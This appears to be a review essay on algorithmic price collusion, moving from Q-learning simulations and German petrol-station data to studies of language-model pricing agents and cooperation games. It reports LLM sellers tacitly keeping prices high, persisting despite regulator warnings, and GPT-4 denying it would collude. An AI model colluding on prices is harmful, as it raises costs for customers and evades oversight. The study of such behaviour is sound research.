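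Carissimo and colleagues are more sceptical. They let two designers choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of their own Q-learners, and simulated all million combinations. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. High prices required the designers to choose their settings together, which they consider a form of explicit collusion. Their market was simpler, with seven prices and all customers buying from the cheaper seller. They also counted profits from the first round, including any lost to experimenting, whereas Luo and colleagues did not count losses during training.

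Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, likewise found that it was hard for both sellers to earn high profits when their programs had different settings, although a more complex program that models its rivals could restore those profits. Whether independent firms would end up with colluding programs seems to depend on how similar the firms are, how much practice costs and which programs are available.

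### Possibility and tendency

The experiment shows that learning programs can reach and maintain prices well above the competitive level in this market without being told to collude or exchanging messages. The folk theorem had already allowed for such prices among patient sellers, so the experiment is instead evidence against the belief that sellers can hardly reach them without communicating. Calvano and colleagues write that policy is lenient toward tacit collusion partly because people find it so difficult. In early laboratory markets, people often colluded tacitly with two sellers but almost never with four, whereas four Q-learners still achieved a profit gain of 56%.

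Q-learners that train together, learn only from the prices they try and gradually stop experimenting tend towards high prices, especially when there are few sellers and few prices to choose from. The evidence does not support the same claim about learning algorithms in general, since more feedback, more exploration or a different learning rule can restore competition. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Field data are needed to show whether the tendency appears in any real market.

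The dispute about punishment matters most for claims about future agents. More capable sellers would also keep prices high to avoid retaliation, but if prices stay high because neither program finds a strategy that would beat the other, a more capable seller might find one and start competing. The audit makes the second explanation more likely for Q-learners with the original settings, so their behaviour is a poor guide to sellers that can reason about a rival's strategy, as language models might.

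## German petrol stations and the step from simulation to market

The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations in Germany. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted such software, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Colluding programs like those in the simulated duopoly could produce this pattern, but so could several other things, and the researchers never saw the software.

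### Finding the adopters

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find cheap petrol. The rule also lets pricing software track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, software that learns from the results of its own pricing became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022) that researchers rarely have such information for any market.

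They therefore inferred adoption from the prices. Two of them describe the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), an article that shares the study's main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for abrupt breaks in how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

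Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters was helping with the cost, and that help shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. The method would mislead if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy centrally at the same time.

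Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them adopted than if none did. The 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated a similar increase of 38% in two-station markets, which came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. It found no change where only one of the two stations adopted. Lone stations are a useful comparison because software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too.

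Many later works still quote the estimates of 9% and 28% from the first version of the paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020). The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The main pattern held after these changes, but the size of the effect is evidently less certain than it appears from any single figure.

Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. In the 2021 version of the paper, margins began to rise only about a year after every station had adopted. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the programs had to learn not to compete, as they do in the simulations.

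### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers use the term extrapolation for inferring what a cause does in one population from what it does in another. Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose that simulated programs keep prices high by learning to punish price cuts, and you want to know whether German software does the same. You could check whether the German software learns to punish price cuts and whether the punishments keep prices high, but then you would have your answer without needing the simulation.

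Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains Steel's proposed solution with the case of aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould. It causes liver cancer in several animal species, but the risk varies because species break it down differently. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Scientists knew the steps from poison to cancer in animals. Steel recommends comparative process tracing, which here means comparing animals and people at a late step through which any effect of the poison must pass. If exposure produces that step in people, earlier differences between the species have not blocked the effect.

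Julian Reiss has questioned whether the method escapes the circle. You still need a reason to think that the late step leads to cancer in people. If you have human evidence for that, you hardly need the animals, while relying on animal evidence assumes that people resemble them at that step. Francesco Guala is less strict about the requirements. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) treats Steel's method as similar to ordinary reasoning by analogy but more detailed, and suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing a process.

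Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable, because people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer. The only question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually want to predict what a policy will do where nobody has tried it. If free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, no statistics from a region without nets can show whether people there would hang them over beds or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests asking the residents, and testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes.

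Germany resembles the aflatoxin case because stations had already adopted the software and margins had risen. Someone forecasting petrol prices in a country where few stations use such software is more like the person planning to distribute bed nets. The forecaster can't learn from existing price data how the programs would react to one another there, but could ask stations which product they plan to buy and run copies of it against each other.

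Applying Steel's method to Germany means looking for a late step between software and high margins, such as a pricing pattern that makes undercutting unprofitable. The immediate price cuts are part of the evidence for such a pattern. But the database that Assad and colleagues describe covers prices and station characteristics, not sales, so they could not calculate whether a station that undercut its rival lost money.

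Even a perfect match at this step would not show whether the software learned to punish price cuts or a programmer told it to, and only the first would support the simulation. This problem doesn't arise in the aflatoxin case, where it doesn't matter how the poison gets to the late step as long as it gets there.

### Capacities and susceptibilities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright approaches the problem through capacities. A cause with a stable capacity makes the same contribution in different settings, even where other causes hide it. Gravity, for example, pulls as hard on a hovering helicopter as on a falling one. If a model isolates such a cause, you can carry its contribution over to the real world, but to predict the result you also need to know which other causes are present and how they combine.

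Economics has few principles comparable to the rules for adding forces in physics, so economists fill their models with assumptions about market structure, and Cartwright warns that the results may depend on those assumptions. This is a serious worry for the simulated duopoly, because in one experiment Q-learners competed normally when they also updated their estimates for prices they had not tried. Raising prices therefore does not look like a stable capacity of learning programs in general.

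*Models and mechanisms*, which sets out comparative process tracing, argues that capacity-based accounts don't adequately explain how to judge a model when you know only a little about its target. The model can't establish that the capacity is stable, so someone has to establish that separately.

James Nguyen draws a weaker conclusion from toy models. On his view, as Sullivan describes it in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, a toy model can represent its target accurately without resembling it, if we translate the result properly. Segregation is inevitable on Schelling's checkerboard, and we translate this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. By the same reasoning, high prices in the simulated duopoly would mean that markets with learning programs are susceptible to high prices.

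A market can be susceptible even if its prices never rise, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. Nguyen's reading therefore suits a possibility result better than reading it as a prediction would. To test whether real markets are susceptible, researchers have to specify the conditions under which prices would rise and then study markets that meet them. German markets in which every station adopted the software are a reasonable place to look, if the software is of the right kind.

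### Comparing the simulation with the market

Khosrowi distinguishes three ways two populations can differ. They can have different amounts of something, such as sellers. The same cause can be stronger in one, for example because customers switch more readily. Or a cause can operate in one and be missing from the other. You can adjust for a difference in amounts if you know its effect, but the adjustment is useless if the cause is missing.

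| | Simulated duopoly | German petrol markets |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Same Q-learner for both sellers | Unknown; rivals may share a product |
| Information | Last prices and own profit | Rivals' prices in real time, own sales, costs, market conditions |
| Learning time | About a million periods | About a year before margins rise |
| Sellers | Two; also tested with three and four | Two or three in the markets with the largest effect |
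| Human oversight | None | Little, according to developers |

The simulation and the petrol market match well on the number of sellers. They match least well on the algorithm, because the simulation studies the algorithm's effect and nobody outside the industry knows which algorithm the stations used. Developers advertise machine learning but reveal little about how their products work. Clark and Ershov say that many such products will use reinforcement learning, which includes far more than Q-learning.

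The extra information could push prices in either direction. Public prices help a program detect a rival's price cut immediately, which should make collusion easier to sustain. But a program that uses sales data to estimate what it would have earned at other prices is more like the Q-learners that competed.

Learning time is harder to reconcile. Frick reports that prices in the German study changed about once an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, which is less than 1% of a million periods and about a sixth of the 50,000 that his neural networks needed. The real software had a head start, because developers first train it on past data. It might also pool data from different stations, and 115 stations together provide a million hourly observations in a year. But programs that learn from pooled data are not independent learners like those in the simulation.

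The delay before margins rose might have nothing to do with software learning. Frick points out that people in a study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos took a similar length of time to learn to coordinate petrol prices. German managers could have learned to coordinate in the same way with faster tools, or could have taken a year to trust the software with more decisions. The 2021 data also ended in December 2018, roughly eighteen months after most of the breaks, so they covered only about half a year of higher margins for most adopters.

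Developers say a large majority of their customers let the pricing software run without intervention. If that is true, the simulation can reasonably leave managers out of daily pricing, but it also leaves out their decision to adopt the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people in a laboratory market chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and the experiment varied whether they could override it. When adoption was voluntary, the experiment found "only limited evidence" that algorithms favoured collusion.

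### Other ways for software to raise prices

Fisher (2025) notes that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several distinct mechanisms, including independent learning. Some of the others might explain the German margins at least as well.

One is speed. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) builds on work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who showed that competing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. The simulated duopoly of the previous section illustrates how. Suppose one seller changes its price only occasionally, while the other uses software that always responds with its most profitable price. The slow seller knows that the other will undercut any price it sets, but that a higher price will draw a higher response. Its best price is 1.64, and the fast seller responds with 1.54, both above the competitive price of 1.47. Without any learning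 or punishment by either program, profits rise from 0.223 each to about 0.24 for the slow seller and 0.29 for the fast one.

Brown and MacKay also found that online retailers of over-the-counter drugs differed in how quickly they could change prices, so this mechanism may matter on the internet. It is less convincing for German petrol, at least in this simple form, because margins would then have risen even when only one of two stations adopted the software. Price matching fits better, since neither station gains much by cutting its price if both stations' software is programmed to match every cut immediately. The industry already knew the idea, as Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. Unlike a price matcher, most of the simulated programs also cut their prices after a rival raised its own.

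Rivals might also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov could not observe which product each station used, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand. But they explain that software that collects data from competing firms could act as a hub that coordinates them. In the simulated duopoly, a single program that set both prices to maximize joint profit would go straight to the monopoly price of 1.93, with no need for punishments.

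This is close to what tenants have alleged about RealPage, an American company whose software helps landlords set rents. By June 2023, Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits claiming that the software let property owners coordinate on higher rents. A similar suit filed that January accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating room prices through a program called Rainmaker. Courts had not yet decided whether the claims were true. Even if true, they would not be evidence that independent programs learn to collude, because the alleged coordination runs through shared data and common software.

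Sharing data doesn't necessarily raise prices either. In a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, firms that share occupancy information compete harder because they can respond to the actual number of vacancies instead of the average. When most rooms are full, a firm has little space for its rivals' customers, so there is less competition for collusion to remove. This is also a toy model, and it shows only that higher prices are not inevitable.

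In the clearest case on Amazon, people agreed to collude and used software to carry out the agreement. Bichler and colleagues cite a British investigation of this cartel, whose members sold posters online and coordinated their prices with simple pricing algorithms. By one estimate, algorithms set the prices of about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling products by 2015, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those algorithms could learn or how many colluded.

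### Agreement without confirmation

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the German study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the 2020 figures and says the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the same early version of the study "weak positive" and noted that it was unclear whether stations used the same algorithm.

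The study provides fairly strong evidence that pricing software weakened competition among German petrol stations, and some evidence that it did so by making price cuts less attractive. We cannot tell from it whether the programs learned to do this independently. The agreement with the simulation may not be a coincidence, but price matching or a common developer could have produced much the same data.

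Similar ambiguities arise in finance. Casini's *Not-so-minimal Models* discusses two simulated stock markets in which large price changes come in clusters, as they do in real ones. In the first, traders switch between groups according to profits and mood. In the second, their trading rules evolve by a process like natural selection. Casini argues that both help to explain real markets. But since both reproduce the clusters, the clusters alone can't show which process produces them in real markets.

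The extrapolator's circle also means that anyone who wants to know whether pricing software raised German petrol margins can read the field study and ignore the simulation. The simulation is still useful for suggesting what to look for inside the software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing products, which would show whether margins rise only where rivals share a developer or also where they use different ones. They also suggest testing the algorithms in simulated scenarios. An authority could, for example, test each product as it was when a station first installed it and as it was a year later, force a price cut in both tests, and check whether only the later version retaliates.

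## Language models setting prices

A seller that uses a large language model to set prices can skip the million periods of training that Q-learners need. The model's training text already covers price wars, discounts and cartels, so the model can set a plausible price from the start. But a small change in its instructions can lead it to set a different price.

### Two prompts in one market

Fish and colleagues put language models in the simulated duopoly from the Q-learning experiments, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. In each of a game's 300 periods, each model received its cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Like the Q-learners, it had no access to the demand curve and could not send messages. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models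 that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

The experiment compared two prompts, which I'll call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both included instructions to treat long-run profit as the top priority and to explore many strategies. The profit prompt also included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt included a suggestion to try risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and a statement that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

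The first version of the study appeared in January 2024, with 21 games for each prompt. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the maximum. With either prompt, GPT-4 answered in 20 out of 20 trials that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt added no new information.

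GPT-4 is now an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 43%, so the high prices were not unique to GPT-4. However, this test used only the profit prompt, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to the prompt's wording as GPT-4.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on another newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, with 76% of games ending above the competitive price, compared with 29%. But the average price with the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level, so the earlier finding that both prompts raise prices did not hold for this model.

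### Do the agents fear a price war?

GPT-4 sometimes wrote in its notes that it wanted to avoid a price war. A model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it chose a price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound finished games to an early period, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. They also erased the model's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

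This is good evidence that the notes influence prices, but weaker evidence about what keeps prices high later, because the researchers changed the notes only in periods 2 to 13. Explicit mentions of price wars were also rare (239 of 88,419 sentences).

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. After a rival's price fell by 10 cents, sellers with the profit prompt lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and sellers with the undercutting prompt lowered theirs by about a fifth of a cent. The researchers describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the average response looks too weak to deter price cuts. A seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60 for one period gains about 0.032. If the rival responds as the profit-prompt sellers did on average, the seller later loses only about 0.019. Sellers might respond more strongly to a sudden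 large cut, which could be tested by forcing one, as in the Q-learning experiment.

Garra found that DeepSeek-V3.1 set higher prices with the profit prompt than with the undercutting prompt, but its punishment was stronger with the undercutting prompt. Stronger punishment therefore does not explain the higher prices with the profit prompt in that model.

### Sellers that differ

Real competitors choose their software separately, so *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several differences between sellers in the same duopoly, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The prompt told patient sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers to use 0, meaning they should care only about current profit. The researchers ran ten games for each condition.

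| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One uses a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One is a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

The effects of patience and data are what the theory of repeated games predicts. Let G be the one-period gain from cutting the price, L the loss in each later period if the rival retaliates for ever, and ρ the chance that the rival notices the cut. Cutting does not pay if the discount factor is at least

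G/(G + ρL).

With both prices at 1.78, the gain G from a cut to 1.60 is about 0.032, and the loss L from retaliation is about 0.099 if retaliation means pricing at the competitive level. A discount factor of 0.24 is enough to deter a seller whose rival always notices a cut. If the rival notices one cut in ten, the required discount factor rises to 0.76, and if the rival never notices, no discount factor is high enough.

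The difference in model size is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues say it can reinforce collusion, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it. But the average price was slightly lower than with two large models, and the sellers took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. So high prices can persist despite the difference in size, but to show that the difference reinforces collusion, they would also need games between two small models.

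The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five games for each condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. When one seller was impatient, the average fell to 2.00, which the researchers count as weaker collusion. But at 2.31 so many customers buy nothing that each seller earns only about 0.24, compared with 0.33 at 2.00. The difference in patience lowered the price, as predicted, but it also brought the sellers closer to the monopoly profit.

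The choice of benchmark also matters for their results on the number of sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the last two columns use the one for each market size.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
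| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market. Five sellers never settled on a stable price. The table gives the lowest price any of them charged in the final period, which was still well above the competitive level. Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but by less than it appears from the original percentages.

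### The model or the way it is deployed?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* compared the cheapest models from four companies in a four-seller market, using a shortened version of the profit prompt. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. The GPT sellers did poorly because they priced too high, not because they competed hard. Their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, so they lost customers. The study concludes that collusion is "a property of the model".

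I doubt this because every Claude seller opened at exactly 2.50, and the prompt said that prices must be between 0 and 5. Claude may simply have started in the middle of the permitted range. The study traces much of the difference between models to where their prices start and where they stop falling, so a prompt with a maximum of 4 might have produced a different ranking.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, kept the model fixed and changed how it was deployed. In their main market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high when it set a new price every period and saw the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In another deployment, it received a summary of its own results at each price and chose a set of price probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods, and prices fell almost to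 cost. Customers kept 15% of the total surplus in the first case and 95% in the second.

To find out which change mattered, they altered the first deployment step by step in the usual duopoly, running five games for each version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the price index, and the complete second deployment reduced it to 0.13. The information given to the model therefore affected prices more than the form of its answer did.

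The researchers selected the 25-period version in earlier trials that favoured settings close to equilibrium, which gave it an advantage. But they selected the 50-period version partly for high prices and profits, and it also became competitive.

These two studies are compatible. One varied the model within a single deployment, the other mostly varied the deployment of a single model, and each found that the factor it varied mattered. To call collusion a property of the model, researchers would have to show that models ranked by how much they collude stay in roughly the same order across many prompts and deployments. Results from the same duopoly suggest how much a single model's behavior can vary.

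| Model | Instructions | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Profit prompt | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit prompt | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting prompt | 1.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | Patient | 2.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | Impatient | 1.05 |

Averaging over prompts does not solve the problem, because the average depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. In the games that Garra used as a baseline, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a price index of 0.57 with the profit prompt and −0.17 with the undercutting prompt. The average is 0.20, which might be read as a mild tendency to collude. With three prompts like the first and one like the second, the average would be 0.39, and with the reverse it would be 0.02. The average would describe the model's behaviour in use only if the prompts resembled the instructions that real sellers write, and nobody has a sample of those.

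A claim about the difference between prompts is better supported. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt in both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, even though the two models' price levels differed. Researchers could test with other models and markets whether telling a model to protect its profits tends to raise its prices.

A seller's prices depend on its rivals, so even a complete description of one seller isn't enough to predict its prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 92%, compared with an average of 76% in markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. With one seller from each of the four companies, the gain was 2%. These differences are suggestive, but none remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixed markets tested.

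Mixing algorithms doesn't reliably prevent high prices either. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage mixing, since a Q-learner and a language model failed to sustain high prices together. But Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after no sale. The model matched the rule's price each time, both kept selling, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. This was a single game, but it shows that two different algorithms can push prices up together.

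Claims about how language models tend to set prices are most useful when they describe a specific deployed seller and state the range of rivals it faces. The seller includes the model, its instructions, what it can see and how often it sets a price. A claim about language models in general would need evidence from many combinations of sellers and rivals.

### Telling sellers not to collude

Wording can raise prices, but it lowered them when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion without explaining how. The average price of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few businesses would willingly keep using the instruction, even though it protected customers.

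Garra tried a warning instead, telling the sellers that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. He compared this with two other remedies, running seven games for each combination of remedy and prompt.

| Remedy | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
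| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

Despite the warning, six of the seven games with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price. The damages worked better. They grew the longer a seller charged above the competitive price, and sellers saw only their reduced profits, without any explanation. A real regulator would find this harder to copy, because it would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

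The third seller chose random prices close to 1.47, and the other two ended up pricing below even the new competitive price. Ordinary competition explains part of that fall, since it would have reduced the price from 1.47 to 1.39 even if the sellers had remained just as willing to collude.

A ban can also have no effect. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied models that chose quantities instead of prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but external enforcement did. The three studies worded the ban differently and used different models and markets, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. A regulator who wanted to require such an instruction would have to test it in each deployment. Asking the model whether it would collude is no substitute, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked.

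### Richer simulations and real shops

Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models could communicate other than through prices and used this to collude. Their behavior was closer to an ordinary cartel than to anything in the duopoly. The experiment suggests that the duopoly may be a conservative test because it removes communication, but it doesn't show whether sellers that can't exchange messages would keep prices high in a more complex environment. An audit that looked only for incriminating messages would catch collusion like that in the Andon Labs experiment but miss collusion through prices alone.

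Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set the prices in a small real shop. These examples show that companies will let such models set prices, but they are not evidence that rival models coordinate. Keppo and colleagues note that the deployments are too recent to have produced much public data, so there is not yet an equivalent of the German petrol study.

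The closest field evidence covers AI pricing in general, which includes much more than language models. Fish and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a firm's markup can rise because it predicts demand better, whatever software its competitors use.

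## Language models in dilemma and commons games

Cooperation between pricing models harms customers, but in a prisoner's dilemma or a shared fishery, the players themselves lose if they fail to cooperate. A model's cooperation rate in these games doesn't measure its character alone, because the rate also depends on the model's instructions, the story around the payoffs, its training data and how well it can calculate.

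### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other early models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The prompt used arbitrary letters for the two moves and stated the number of rounds.

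One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and the researchers describe the model as "particularly unforgiving and selfish". Their scores support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 could have earned 100 points by always defecting, but it cooperated in every round and earned 80. It also cooperated throughout with a copy of itself, even in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. The unforgiving GRIM strategy would have played these games the same way. Refusing to forgive also raised GPT-4's score against the program that defected once, from the 72 points it would have earned by always cooperating to 90.

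GPT-4 remained unforgiving when the researchers changed the letters, the order of the options and the cover story, with a few exceptions when the payoffs were in coins. It cooperated again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. When they told it that its partner would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds.

### Newer models contribute less

Researchers often test larger groups with a public goods game. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each of three players has 1 point and can keep it or put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5 points. If one player keeps their point, that player ends up with 2 and the others with 1. A player gets back only half a point from the point they contribute, so they always end up with more by keeping it.

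In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less likely to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less in repeated play. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar result from a public goods experiment in which players could pay to punish each other. Reasoning models contributed less and avoided paying to punish.

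But explicit reasoning may not be the cause. In single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning switched off, and so did a small Qwen model not built for reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all kinds of models on text produced by reasoning models.

The models were also told to maximize their own points. Defecting does that in a single-round dilemma, so a model that follows instructions better will look less cooperative. As with pricing agents, a test is most informative about deployment when it uses the instructions a real owner would give.

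### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which the players share a resource that they can destroy. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model spend twelve months managing a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all five choices at once. It then reveals how much each agent took, and the agents discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

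If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x, it will hold 2(h − x) tons next month, up to the limit. The stock doesn't shrink as long as x is at most h/2. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. The table shows what happens if each agent tries to take 12.

| Month | Fish at start | Catch | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
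| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that each take 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over a year. If each takes two tons more per month, the lake is empty in the third month. If they empty it at once, each gets only 20 tons. Even a group of entirely selfish agents therefore has good reason to avoid an early collapse.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the other models never did, and many destroyed the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk. When the researchers prevented the more successful models from talking, the models' overuse of the resource rose by 22%.

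*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) reran the fishery with three runs per model and found that the same models passed and failed. Those models are now old, but the study also tested DeepSeek-V3, which caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per agent. In mixed groups, the weaker GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month and then usually agreed to take less, but sometimes too late. Suppose two agents take 20 tons in the first month and three take 10. The lake then starts the second month with 60 tons, which supports a catch of only 6 tons each. If everyone then takes the usual 10 tons, the lake is empty in the third month. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, two of the three runs failed, after three and four months.

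Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery, where an agent that catches too little and has no savings starves and drops out permanently. The lake could supply 50 units a month and the group needed 35, but only 52.5% of groups got through the year without anyone starving. When agents could write and vote on binding laws, this rose to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. None of the eight is among today's leading models, so their failures are a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

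### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the failing models couldn't foresee the results of their catches, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. The sentence was meant to encourage universalization, the moral practice of judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it. With it, the resource lasted four months longer on average. In the rerun by Curvo and colleagues, adding the sentence made the resource last twelve months instead of one for GPT-4o-mini.

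But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which a model could use without any moral reasoning. Researchers could separate the two effects with one prompt that includes the limit without mentioning everyone, and another that includes the question without the limit.

Other results suggest that the calculation was a large part of the problem. When models had to choose a catch without interacting with a group, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource from collapsing for longer. This correlation is only suggestive, because stronger models also tend to negotiate better.

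Agents can also pass the test without any moral ideas. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple Q-learners, which have no language, on the same fishery. One algorithm learned a single action for all five agents, which builds universalization into the program. Each of its agents caught the full 120 tons. Other learners also kept the fishery from collapsing during the year, but they shared the fish unequally and overfished in 16% of their monthly choices.

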